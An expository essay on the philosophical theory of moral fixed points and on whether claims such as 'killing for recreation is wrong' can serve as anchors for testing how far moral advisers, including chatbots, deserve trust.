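# Moral fixed points as anchors for calibrating a moral judge

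## What are moral fixed points, and why test a moral judge against them?

Moral fixed points are specific moral claims that, according to some philosophers, no recognisable morality could leave out. The usual examples are that it is wrong to kill people for recreation or to humiliate someone purely for pleasure. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who named these claims, argue that moral concepts guarantee their truth. Other philosophers give a more modest explanation of why these claims are so firm, and a few deny that any moral claim is true. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true, but it also bears on the practical problem of how to test a moral judge.

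Suppose a woman must decide whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home that he always said he dreaded. She can ask a friend, a priest, a hospital ethics committee or a chatbot. She has no list of correct answers to check their advice against, and no test as simple as comparing a forecaster's predictions with last week's weather. But she can ask an adviser moral questions she already knows the answers to. An adviser who saw nothing wrong with humiliating a frail patient for fun would be a bad guide to her father's care, however fluent the advice. It is much less clear what she learns from a correct answer, which nearly every adviser will give.

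Many people now take such questions to AI systems. In a study reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and only 12% said they never did. The participants were frequent chatbot users (87% used one for some purpose at least a few times a week), so the share in the general population may well be lower. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI, describes people who asked whether they were doing the right thing, accepted the AI's verdict on matters such as spending, dating or drug use, and often adopted its standards. Some of the people quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) valued AI as a partner in thinking through ethical dilemmas, while others doubted that it should have any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs.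 Judging whether such trust or doubt is justified requires some way of finding out how good the advice is.

### Anchors and calibration

In this report, a moral judge is any person, group or system, such as a friend, a committee or a chatbot, that gives moral verdicts others might rely on. People mostly want a judge's help with contested cases, which are moral questions on which informed and careful people still disagree. Assisted suicide is one example. Deininger and Grimm (2024) note in *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning* that Austria was debating whether to allow it while they wrote.

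An anchor is a moral claim that a tester treats as a known answer. Fixed points are the obvious candidates, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list of them includes claims like these:

- It is pro tanto wrong to kill a fellow person for recreation.
- It is pro tanto wrong to break a promise on which someone else is relying, merely because keeping it is inconvenient.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and costs very little.

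"Pro tanto" means "as far as one consideration goes". A man who promised to drive a colleague to the airport, but takes a bleeding stranger to hospital instead, has still broken a promise. That counts against what he did, though far less than the stranger's life counts in favour. The qualifier makes a fixed point easier to defend, because its defender does not have to rule out every unusual exception. It also makes the fixed point a weaker test, because a judge could agree that a broken promise always counts against an act and still have no sense of how much. Someone making a decision usually wants to know what to do after weighing everything.

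Calibrating a judge means deciding how much to trust its verdicts by comparing some of them with known answers. The word comes from instruments. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer by checking that it reads 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in water boiling at sea level. If it does, the staff will trust its reading in a bath whose temperature they do not know.

Whether anyone can do the same with advice on open-ended decisions is disputed. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines trust calibration as the match between how trustworthy an AI system seems and how trustworthy it is. Measuring that match, the paper argues, presupposes an oracle, meaning a way to determine which outputs are correct. An oracle exists for the shortest path between two places but not for most of life's larger decisions, and the paper concludes that trust calibration isn't appropriate for them.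 Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes a similar complaint within philosophy. Critics, including Robert Cummins, say that nobody can calibrate the intuitive verdicts on cases from which philosophers build theories, and that the theories may therefore reflect quirks of the human mind.

Anchors partly address both complaints. They provide answers to easier questions, though not to those about the care home or assisted suicide. That would be enough to start with, provided that a tester's knowledge of the anchors does not rest on the same uncalibrated intuitions that Cummins distrusts.

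Some anchoring seems hard to avoid, even in a test designed to do without known answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) attempts such a test, and describes an "acute bootstrapping problem" in letting one language model grade the moral competence of another. The researchers give a model pairs of short stories that differ only in ways that should not matter morally, and check whether it picks out the same moral features in both. This is a sensible test of consistency, but a model that overlooked the same cruelty in both stories would pass it. The test also depends on the researchers' moral judgment about which differences should not matter, which they treat as known.

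### Three strengths of fixity

Philosophers can mean quite different things when they call a moral claim fixed, and the meaning affects what a tester may conclude when a judge rejects the claim.

The mildest sense comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) observes that people feel sure that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority. He calls the firm convictions "provisional fixed points". Any theory of justice has to fit them, and a theory that does can then guide people where they are in doubt. But the convictions can still be revised. If an otherwise attractive set of principles clashes with a firm conviction, one may change either, going back and forth until the two agree. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium, and he does not appeal to self-evidence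 to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts this method with views that treat certain moral judgments or principles as beyond revision.

A claim can also be fixed in the sense that no sane person doubts it in practice. Someone who earnestly asked for evidence that it is wrong to kill a harmless passer-by would strike most people as alarming rather than intellectually cautious. Several philosophers who draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes on certainty think that moral reasoning rests on convictions of this kind, which people show in how they live and seldom need to state. Deininger and Grimm are sceptical, arguing that one can intelligibly doubt even "killing is wrong" and "slavery is unjust", and that only rules with no moral content, such as treating equals equally, are beyond doubt in the strictest sense. That would be a problem for testing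 a moral judge, because such rules don't provide answers to check its judgements against.

In the strongest sense, a moral fixed point is a conceptual truth, a claim made true by the nature of the concepts in it, just as it is true that bachelors are unmarried. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim this status for their fixed points. On their view, the nature of the concept of wrongness guarantees that recreational killing falls under it, at least for beings like us in a world like ours.

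If a judge rejects a provisional anchor, the tester has to consider that she may have missed something and the judge may be right, because she has already granted that her conviction is open to revision. If the anchor is a claim that nobody doubts in practice, she will find that possibility very hard to take seriously, but her inability to doubt the claim does not make it true. Only a conceptual guarantee that the anchor is true entitles her to attribute the whole disagreement to an error by the judge. Such a guarantee is much harder to establish than a shared conviction, so a tester who insists on one may end up with fewer anchors, or none.

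Three positions in metaethics bear on this choice. Moral realism, as Prabhpal Singh defines it, holds that moral claims can be true or false, that some of them are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. Nonnaturalism is the view that there are moral truths that natural facts (roughly, the facts the sciences study) do not make true by themselves. The fixed points are central to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's defence of this view. Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are meant to state truths, but hold that none of them does. *Ethics Without Errors* points out that, on the universal form of this theory, even a person who asserts that torturing babies for fun is wrong has made a mistake. If error theorists are right, there are no correct moral answers and so no anchors. A community might still want to test whether an adviser shares its convictions,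 but the test would measure only agreement with the community.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for trusting a judge because it gets the fixed points right runs as follows:

1. Some moral claims are fixed.
2. We can tell which claims these are.
3. The judge gets them right.
4. They are numerous and varied enough for success on them to be evidence about other moral questions.
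5. So the judge's wider verdicts deserve trust.

Step 1 requires that at least one moral claim with definite content be fixed in a sense strong enough for the tester's purpose. Error theorists reject this step outright. A follower of Rawls can accept it if "fixed" means provisionally fixed, but must then hold the conclusion just as provisionally.

Some claims could be fixed even though nobody can reliably identify them, and in that case step 2 fails. Confidence alone is a poor guide to which claims are fixed. Deininger and Grimm note that in the United States of the 1830s, people could still defend slavery and make sense to their contemporaries. A slaveholder choosing anchors then might have sincerely listed the permissibility of slavery, and would have failed every abolitionist who took the test. A tester today has to explain why her list is better than his, and a sceptic will want an explanation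 that does not rely on the moral judgment that produced the list.

Step 3 is the only step a tester can settle by questioning the judge, but she must still decide what counts as getting a claim right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction from recent work on AI between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the ability to give them for morally appropriate reasons. An applicant for a seat on an ethics committee can perform well without being competent, because she knows which answers the interviewers hope to hear. Similarly, a system may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues named the facsimile problem. Step 3 tests only performance, but failing it is still informative, because a tester with good anchors can reject a judge that approves of recreational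 killing without needing a theory about contested cases.

Most of the difficulty lies in step 4. Two known temperatures are enough to calibrate a thermometer because the liquid in the tube expands at a nearly even rate, so an instrument that is right at zero and at a hundred will be about right at forty. Rawls can also connect the anchors to other cases because he is testing a theory, and anyone can read its principles and see how the ones that condemn religious intolerance apply to the distribution of wealth. A priest or a chatbot may have no such principles to inspect. For the test to work, whatever leads the judge to the right answers on the anchors must also help it with the contested cases, and the facsimile problem is one reason to doubt that it does.

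A judge can pass the clear cases and still be unprepared for harder ones that lack the same features. Killing for recreation involves an idle motive and, normally, an unwilling victim. Both features are missing when a doctor helps a dying patient who has asked to die, so a judge that relied on them to condemn recreational killing has no basis for judging this case. Adding similar cases doesn't help much, since ten versions of the ban on cruelty for fun test roughly the same thing. Even a long list can't distinguish good judges from bad ones if they all pass.

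Step 5 follows only if the evidence is strong as well as genuine, since success on the anchors might make it only slightly more likely that a judge is reliable. The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the trust is for. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects that trust calibration reduces a decision to whether to trust or not, and the objection also applies to moral advice. The woman with the ailing father might let a well-tested adviser settle the matter when she is evenly torn, or prompt her to think again, and still refuse to let it overrule her when she is sure. There could be enough evidence to trust an adviser for the first use but far too little for the last.

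## Why would moral concepts guarantee that some acts are wrong?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, set out the theory behind the strongest kind of anchor. On their view, anyone who fully understands what wrongness is can see that killing people for recreation is wrong, so a judge who denies this doesn't fully understand the concept. In much the same way, anyone who understands what a set is can see that sets with the same members are the same set.

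Cuneo and Shafer-Landau developed the theory of moral fixed points to answer critics of moral nonnaturalism, not to test moral judges. Anyone who uses it for testing still has to ask which claims it covers and what is supposed to guarantee that they are true.

### The ten examples

Philosophers have often tried to mark morality off from other sets of norms by its form. R. M. Hare, for instance, held that a commitment is moral if it is universalizable and of overriding importance. A consistent fanatic's code could pass that test whatever it required. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mark morality off by its content instead. Something counts as a moral system, they propose, only if it includes a wide enough range of claims like these ten:

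- Killing a fellow person for recreation is wrong.
- Breaking a promise on which someone is relying, merely for convenience, is wrong.
- Humiliating people just for pleasure is wrong.
- Torturing people just because they have inconvenienced you is wrong.
- Imposing severe burdens on people just because of how they look is wrong.
- Killing many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire is wrong.
- Expressing gratitude to a benefactor who made a large sacrifice purely for others' sake is morally admirable.
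- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.
- When acting justly costs nothing, one should, other things being equal, act justly.
- Other people's interests sometimes matter more, morally, than one's own.

"Wrong" means pro tanto wrong throughout. Much of the list's plausibility comes from words such as "just" and "merely", which rule out the usual excuses. For example, the third claim doesn't cover a man who humiliates a bully to stop him. Most of the examples also describe the act in nonmoral terms, unlike "murder is wrong", which is trivially true because we call a killing murder only if we already think it wrongful. The example about acting justly is closer to this trivial kind, since "justly" is itself a moral word.

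Strictly, each claim applies only to "beings like us" in "a world such as ours". Beings like us are mortal and embodied, feel pleasure and pain, can form friendships, have some empathy and can reason at least a little. A world such as ours has laws of nature close to the actual ones, and people in it do not pop in and out of existence. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add the restriction because killing for fun might not be even pro tanto wrong in, for example, a world where anyone who dies by violence regenerates a short time later. They doubt that there are any genuine exceptions like this, but the restriction means they don't have to prove it.

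Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call a body of moral claims for such beings in such a world a "minimally eccentric moral system" if it is consistent and reasonably comprehensive. A comprehensive system covers nearly all the situations people might face and, together with the facts, yields verdicts in many of them, though it may leave some questions without a definite answer. Their central thesis is that any minimally eccentric moral system must include an array of the fixed points. They picture an atlas of all possible sets of norms, on which the fixed points mark the border between morality and territories such as prudence or etiquette. The fixed points need not be morality's foundations, since the theory would still hold if they all followed from some deeper principle.

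Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that a person who rejects a few of the fixed points is to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and that one who rejects a large number is not thinking about morality at all. They do not say how many that takes. They concede that their list is incomplete and may contain mistakes, so a tester could accept the whole theory and still choose a bad anchor. They also do not try to explain why anyone should live by morality rather than by "schmorality", their name for a rival set of norms that leaves out some central fixed points.

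The idea has precedents. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that competent moral thought partly consists in accepting certain first principles of morals. Philippa Foot, arguing against Hare in the twentieth century, pointed to words such as "rude" and "just", which describe and evaluate at once. Nobody can make it rude to sit quietly at home just by disapproving of it, because the meaning of "rude" limits what can count as rude. Philosophers call such words thick and usually contrast them with thin words like "wrong", which seem to have no such limits. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think the contrast is overdrawn and "wrong" has limits too. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, combines their approach with something like Hare's. He counts an act as morally good if it is overall important to do because of a universalisable principle that belongs to a system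 containing almost all of certain fixed points.

### From concepts to guaranteed truths

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that a border of this kind is more than a convention, unlike the border between a novel and a novella. They rely on what they call the traditional view of concepts, which they trace from Aristotle to the logician Gottlob Frege.

On this view, a concept is an abstract way of thinking about something, not a word or an idea in someone's head. Many people can share a concept, and it would exist even if nobody ever used it. An English speaker and a French speaker who both judge a remark cruel use different words but the same concept. Concepts make up propositions, which are the things people believe or doubt. The proposition that recreational killing is wrong is made up mainly of the concepts of recreational killing and of wrongness.

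Finally, the view holds that concepts have essences, meaning whatever makes a concept the one it is. English speakers could have used the same word "wrong" to mean "purple", but the concept of wrongness could not have been about the colour purple. Part of its essence is that it applies to exactly the things that are wrong, if there are any.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call a proposition of the form "X is F" a conceptual truth if it is part of the essence of the concept F that, necessarily, whatever satisfies the concept X also satisfies F. For example, "the recreational killing of a fellow person is wrong" is a conceptual truth if applying to every such killing is part of what makes the concept of wrongness the concept it is.

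Evers and Streumer (2016) reject the theory in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, but they explain clearly how it would apply to a single case. Suppose Fred is killing someone for recreation. The police can establish this from witnesses and from what Fred says about his motives. On the theory, this fact and the general truth that recreational killing is wrong together make it true that Fred's action is wrong, so nobody has to discover a further moral fact.

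In the stock example of a conceptual truth, that bachelors are unmarried, the guarantee seems to come from the first concept, because being unmarried is part of what it is to be a bachelor. But wrongness is not part of the description "killing someone for recreation". If the guarantee comes from the concept of wrongness instead, someone has to explain how that concept could determine whether a kind of act is wrong when no short definition of wrongness would include that kind of act. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offer their formula only as a sufficient condition, and leave open whether the essence of the first concept could ever provide the guarantee by itself.

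Normally a fact makes a claim true. "The president owns a pair of glasses," for example, is true because he owns a pair. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that conceptual truths don't need a fact to make them true, and that some of them help to make facts. In their example, a senior academic with a sadistic streak humiliates a junior colleague at a party with a clever put-down. The remark is wrong partly because of its natural features, such as the distress it causes, and partly because it falls under the standard that humiliating people just for pleasure is wrong. The two philosophers borrow a comparison from William FitzPatrick, another nonnaturalist. Speed and reliability make a computer good only given the standards for computers, just as sharpness is a merit in a knife but not in a coffee cup. Particularists, who think morality has no general standards or no use for them, will reject this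 appeal to standards. For those who accept it, nonnatural truths help to explain why particular acts are wrong, even if wrongness itself turns out to be a natural property.

### Four signs of a conceptual truth

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe four marks that conceptual truths tend to have, and argue that the fixed points have all four. They have no general test for conceptual truths.

One mark is necessity, meaning that the claim, if true, could not have been false. The claim that killing for fun is wrong seems to meet this condition once it is restricted to beings like us in a world like ours. The world of regenerating victims is then no counterexample. A counterexample would have to be a world much like this one, with people much like us, in which such a killing had nothing wrong with it. But necessity alone does not show that a claim is conceptual, since, as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau acknowledge,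 some necessary truths are not conceptual.

Framework status is the mark that matters most to the picture of an atlas. A claim has framework status if leaving it out would change the subject. They suggest that someone who talks about God but denies that God is a perfect being is probably not using the theistic concept of God. One moral fixed point is that other people's interests sometimes matter more than one's own. Norms that always put one's own interests first look like a guide to prudence rather than a morality. This example is less secure than the one about recreational killing, because ethics courses commonly present ethical egoism, the view that people ought always to do what is best for themselves, as a moral theory, though an unpopular one.

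People who understand a conceptual truth also tend to be bewildered when someone denies it. If a diner sincerely insisted that there would be nothing wrong with torturing a waiter for bringing the soup late, most listeners would wonder whether they had misheard. Even Sharon Street, a prominent critic of moral realism whom Cuneo and Shafer-Landau cite, writes that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of her captive mother is wrong. But people would be just as bewildered by someone who denied that there are any cats, and it is not a conceptual truth that cats exist. So bewilderment shows that a claim is extremely firm, but not why it is.

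The fourth mark is that a person can know the claim simply by understanding its concepts and how they are related. Understanding what humiliation, pleasure and wrongness are seems enough to know that humiliating people just for pleasure is wrong, whereas finding out whether a particular remark humiliated someone requires watching the victim's face or asking her. People may need experience to acquire those concepts, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do not claim that such knowledge is immune to later evidence.

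They say explicitly that a claim with all four marks might still not be a conceptual truth. The marks only give good reason to think that it is one. Two of the marks also apply to the fixed points only conditionally. *If* the fixed points are true, they are necessarily true, and *if* anyone can know them, understanding them is enough to know them. Someone who thinks that nothing is wrong can accept both conditionals, and Evers and Streumer base an objection on this. The marks are also not unique to morality. Kyriacou argues in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points* that the same kind of reasoning yields fixed points about knowledge and justified belief.

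### How a conceptual truth can be news

Many philosophers think of conceptual truths as trivial, like "all red things are red". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that some are substantive and far from obvious. One of their examples is that a justified, true belief may not be knowledge. A man who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified, true belief about the time but does not know it. If this is a conceptual truth, it was not obvious even to philosophers who understood the concept of knowledge well, since it became widely accepted only after Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963.

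Moral fixed points raise a more specific puzzle, because they concern mortal creatures who feel pain, and the concept of wrongness doesn't seem to contain any information about human psychology. To solve it, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between immediate and mediate essence. The immediate essence of the set whose only member is Socrates includes containing Socrates, and Socrates' own immediate essence includes being human. Fine therefore counts containing a human being as part of the set's mediate essence, which one reaches by following a chain from the nature of one thing to the nature of another.

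Concepts can form similar chains. Suppose it belongs to the immediate essence of the concept "human being" that it applies only to material objects, and to the immediate essence of "material object" that it applies only to things extended in space. Then "human beings are extended in space" is a mediate conceptual truth. For wrongness, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau sketch this chain:

1. The concept of wrongness applies only to the behaviour of rational agents.
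2. Rational agents can form intentions and carry them out.
3. The concept of an agent with intentions must apply to ordinary human beings.
4. Ordinary human beings are mortal, embodied and able to suffer.

So the concept of wrongness has implications for beings like us after all, even though no statement of its immediate essence would mention them.

This is the thinnest part of the theory. The chain ends with a description of the creatures whose behaviour can be wrong, and none of its links is the claim that killing them for fun is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau concede that the chain does not establish any fixed point as a mediate conceptual truth; it only illustrates how the concept could have a bearing on human beings. Even for that purpose the third link is doubtful. One can explain what it is to act on intentions without mentioning human beings, so they do not obviously belong to the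 essence of that concept as Socrates belongs to the essence of the set containing only him. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mention that a different chain might start from the nonmoral concept of recreational killing, but they do not build it.

In the introduction to their later book *The Moral Universe*, John Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest that the moral status of certain kinds of acts is part of what those acts are. If wrongness belongs to the nature of killing for fun, then the connection between the two does not depend entirely on the concept of wrongness. They still hold that fixed points are conceptual truths, and they add new examples, such as the requirement to protect one's children from lethal danger. They also appeal to essences in their 2023 paper *The Source of Normativity*.

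People can doubt even a conceptual truth. While thinking about 2 + 3 = 5, most people cannot imagine how there could be no numbers, but a clever argument against the existence of numbers may make them wonder afterwards. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that the fixed points can be doubted in the same way. They grant that the fixed points could turn out to be false, as have other propositions that seemed evidently true even after long reflection. So the tester may be wrong about whether her anchor is a conceptual truth, though if it is, a judge who rejects it is mistaken.

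### What the theory is meant to explain

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave the defense of the traditional view of concepts for another occasion. Their case is mostly indirect, in that they argue that realists should accept the theory because it answers several standard objections to nonnaturalism, including an evolutionary objection based on how people came to hold their moral beliefs.

One of these objections starts from the fact that two acts cannot differ morally if they are alike in every other respect. If wrongness is something over and above an act's natural features, it is puzzling that it never varies independently of them. Tristram McPherson argues that nonnaturalists have to accept that this connection has no explanation, and that this counts against their view. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that it may have one, because the essence of the concept of wrongness could guarantee that acts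 with certain natural features are wrong. McPherson anticipated this kind of reply and objected that nobody can create necessary connections by defining words. Someone could introduce the word "kats" for cats and declare it true by definition that all kats wear hats, but cats still would not wear hats. The reply is that concepts, unlike words, do not get their essences from anyone's decision. That is consistent, but it explains the connection only as well as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can explain why the concept of wrongness has the essence they attribute to it.

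The theory also has to answer the open question argument, which philosophers associate with G. E. Moore and which nonnaturalists themselves like. According to this argument, one can take any natural feature of an act and still sensibly ask whether the act is wrong. If wrongness were just that feature, the question would be as pointless as asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. But if the fixed points are conceptual truths, "this was a killing for fun, but was it wrong?" does not look like an open question.

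Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that nonnaturalists don't need the sweeping premise about every natural feature, because they can test proposed identities one at a time. If someone says that being wrong is the same thing as causing great pain, nonnaturalists can ask whether an act might cause great pain without being wrong. A woman who runs a marathon may cause herself great pain and do nothing wrong, which is some evidence that the two are different. This test doesn't threaten the fixed points, because they don't state identities. Killing for fun and breaking a promise for convenience are both wrong, so wrongness can't be the same thing as either. The reply works, but eliminating candidates one by one can never show that no natural feature is identical with wrongness.

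### Dissenters and disagreement

If the fixed points are conceptual truths, people who reject them must have some shortcoming in their grasp or use of moral concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call it a conceptual deficiency, and illustrate it with an imaginary nihilist who denies that anything is wrong. He has normal beliefs about the world. He may hate cruelty, and the killing of a child may even seem wrong to him. They describe four kinds of deficiency that might explain his denial:

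- He may lack the concept of wrongness altogether.
- He may have an inadequate grasp of it, and fail to see that it applies to some of the clearest cases.
- He may have a confused grasp of it, like someone who thinks that nothing done to a conquered enemy could be wrong.
- He may fail to appreciate or acknowledge what the concept plainly implies, because something in his psychology or situation gets in the way.

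The last kind includes both a philosopher whom J. L. Mackie has convinced that moral facts would be too strange to exist and the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, who justified the slaughter he ordered by his love of his people. Neither need misapply the word "wrong" in ordinary conversation, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau stress that a deficient thinker need not be confused. He may also have moral failings deeper than the conceptual one. The diagnosis is still contentious. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, thinks the theory's implications about error theorists are a reason to doubt it.

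Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use the notion of deficiency mainly to answer arguments from moral disagreement. Some critics say that people disagree so deeply about morality that there are probably no moral truths. Others say that even if there are, the disagreement leaves nobody entitled to confidence in their moral beliefs. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau respond that only disagreement among competent people counts. Tens of millions of people reject the scientific consensus that the Earth is more than 7,000 years old, but that gives geologists no reason to lose confidence. They add that nearly everyone in every period and culture has accepted the fixed points, and they attribute the few exceptions to bias, ignorance, limited imagination or unsound philosophical arguments. On their view, moral competence includes a disposition to affirm the fixed points on reflection, so fully competent people could not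 disagree about them even in principle.

The historical claim should be assessed separately from the claim about competence. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau cite no evidence that acceptance of the fixed points is nearly universal, though the careful wording of the fixed points makes this easier to believe. Even a slaveholder in the 1830s could have agreed that it is wrong to impose severe burdens on people just because of how they look, and said that his own reasons for racial slavery were supposed differences of ability or the will of God. He could therefore have passed the test without giving up his defense of slavery.

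Competent people cannot disagree about the fixed points because of how Cuneo and Shafer-Landau define competence. They make accepting the fixed points a condition of competence because they assume that the fixed points are conceptual truths, so the definition cannot reassure anyone who doubts that assumption. They recognise that nihilists will reject the diagnosis of incompetence, and do not claim to have shown them wrong. They also admit that their reply does not by itself defend moral beliefs outside the list, where most real disagreement lies.

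## Do people who deny the fixed points misunderstand moral concepts?

A tester who accepts Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's theory will conclude that a judge who denies that killing for recreation is wrong has a conceptual deficiency. Critics have attacked this part of the theory most, because two kinds of people deny fixed points while seeming to understand moral language well. Immoralists admire what nearly everyone else condemns. Error theorists, at least while doing philosophy, hold that nothing is wrong. If either group understands moral concepts as well as anyone does, the fixed points are not conceptual truths, and the tester loses her strongest reason for blaming every disagreement on the judge.

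### Immoralists

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's example of an immoralist is Nietzsche in some of his moods, when he celebrates power and the subjugation of the weak and denies that compassion is a virtue. Someone might go further and sincerely call killing for recreation admirable. If he is using "admirable" in a nonmoral sense, to mean that such killings serve his own ends or those of his gang, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think he has made no conceptual mistake. He and his critics are then not having a moral disagreement, though they may still disagree about what people have most reason to do. But if he means that the killings are *morally* admirable, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think he has made a conceptual error.

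They don't think this diagnosis is harsh. Almost everyone rejects immoralism, and people who have never heard of moral conceptual truths already accuse the immoralist of moral blindness and bad reasoning. He can also have a conceptual deficiency and still be highly intelligent, well informed about nonmoral facts, and good at getting what he wants. They also don't accept that brilliant people must agree about conceptual truths, since some of these truths are hard to see.

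But this diagnosis treats every apparent denial of a fixed point as either a change of subject or a failure of competence, so it is hard to see what an immoralist could say that would count as evidence against the list. Swinburne's "almost all" is less strict, since it allows a person to reject one of the fixed points and still have a recognisably moral outlook.

A tester can usually handle immoralists without settling whether they misunderstand moral concepts. If a judge calls a cruel prank "good", she should ask whether he means that it was funny. If he means that it was morally good, she has enough reason not to take his advice about a frail parent, whether his failing is conceptual or only moral.

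### What error theorists and nonnaturalists agree on

Ingram, who is sympathetic to nonnaturalism, argues that the theory fails to account for error theorists. As he describes them, error theorists agree with nonnaturalists that calling an act wrong commits the speaker to the existence of nonnatural moral properties, but they deny that any such properties exist. Ingram infers that nonnaturalists cannot accuse error theorists of lacking or misunderstanding moral concepts, because the two sides disagree only about metaphysics.

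The only accusation left is that error theorists fail to see what their concepts imply. Ingram says that unless Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have an independent reason to believe this, they are making the accusation only because their theory requires it. They do answer a milder complaint, that the accusation is uncharitable. They say that error theorists need not have made any silly mistake, because sophisticated but unsound arguments have misled them. Ingram accepts that this is charitable, but it still doesn't show that the accusation is true.

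Cuneo and Shafer-Landau come closest to giving an independent reason when they criticise the error theorist for giving up a highly evident claim, that recreational killing is wrong, because of a much more controversial one. The controversial claim might be that there are no categorical reasons, meaning reasons that apply to people whatever they want, or that evolution has thoroughly contaminated our moral judgments. It seems wiser to keep the evident claim and doubt the controversial one.

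Ingram replies that philosophers make this kind of trade all the time. Most people find it very plausible that time is real, that human beings have free will and that they have fairly stable characters, yet there are philosophers who reject each of these claims because of disputed arguments. He then gives a rough guide to philosophical inquiry:

1. Identify your intuitions about a subject and make them consistent.
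2. Develop a theory that would vindicate those intuitions, and test it by the usual standards for theories.
3. If the theory fails, revise it.
4. If it still fails, accept that the intuitions were mistaken, and explain why.

An error theorist may have followed this guide. She starts out as sure as anyone that killing for fun is wrong. She decides that nonnaturalism would best vindicate her moral intuitions, but she finds nonnatural properties too mysterious to accept. She then tries to explain morality in natural terms and finds that this does not vindicate her intuitions. With no theories left to try, she gives up the intuitions. Nonnaturalists and naturalists will each say that she abandoned their theory too quickly. Even if one of them is right, Ingram sees nothing wrong with her method, and therefore no reason to call her conceptually deficient.

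This weakens the charge without refuting it. People can reason respectably and still miss a conceptual truth, as philosophers before Gettier did if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right about knowledge. Ingram may also be too quick to conclude that the two sides share an understanding of wrongness. Two people can agree that a promise binds whoever makes it but disagree about whether words spoken at gunpoint are a promise. Still, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau need to support their charge, and Ingram is right that criticising a common philosophical method does little to support it.

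A tester therefore has to ask why a judge rejects an anchor. Someone who condemns lying but sees nothing wrong with killing for fun has a strange idea of wrongness. But a person might also reject the anchor because they think there are no moral properties, and so nothing is wrong. That person may know perfectly well which acts other people condemn and why. Both reject the anchor, but only the first person's answer gives the tester reason to doubt that they understand morality.

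### Kyriacou's charge of intellectual vice

Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, defends Cuneo and Shafer-Landau. He objects, as David Killoren had before him, that Ingram offers no alternative explanation of why the fixed points have the four marks of conceptual truths. Ingram argues that there are no moral fixed points because error theorists are not conceptually deficient. Someone who finds Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's explanation of the marks convincing can instead start from the fixed points and conclude that error theorists are deficient.

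Kyriacou also tries to say more precisely what is wrong with the error theorist's method. He suggests that the method relies on a very strict naturalism, which treats keeping the list of what exists short as more important than explaining how ordinary moral convictions could be true. He thinks a looser naturalism might allow those convictions to be true.

His most original suggestion is that character helps explain who masters moral concepts. A callous or sadistic person may be unable to see that torturing children for fun is wrong. He mentions psychopaths, because some philosophers, psychologists and psychiatrists think they may process a word like "kill" or "rape" much as they process "table" or "tree". If so, they may lack some moral concepts entirely.

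Kyriacou admits that error theorists aren't like this. They find it as obvious as anyone that torturing children is wrong, and resist the thought only when they step back and theorise. He calls them "meta-conceptually" deficient because they grasp the fixed points intuitively, but a theory keeps them from acknowledging what they grasp. They may therefore know that torture is wrong without knowing that they know it. Kyriacou compares this to Hume's observation about induction. People think they know that bread will nourish them tomorrow as it did today, but on reflection they can come to doubt that they know this. Jonas Olson, a leading error theorist, grants that someone can believe a moral claim and still be disposed to reject it in reflective, detached moments. Kyriacou calls the error theorist's condition "theory-induced blindness", borrowing the phrase from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman,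 and suggests that intellectual vices may help to cause it, in particular a stubborn and narrow-minded attachment to strict naturalism.

Ingram (2018), in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, answers that a charge of vice without adequate evidence is no better than name-calling, and he thinks Kyriacou will struggle to find the evidence. Kyriacou has to show that error theorists are guilty of misconduct before asking which vice explains it. Giving up an intuition for a theory is right if the theory is correct and the intuition mistaken. So Kyriacou must first establish that the fixed points are conceptual truths, which is what the two sides dispute.

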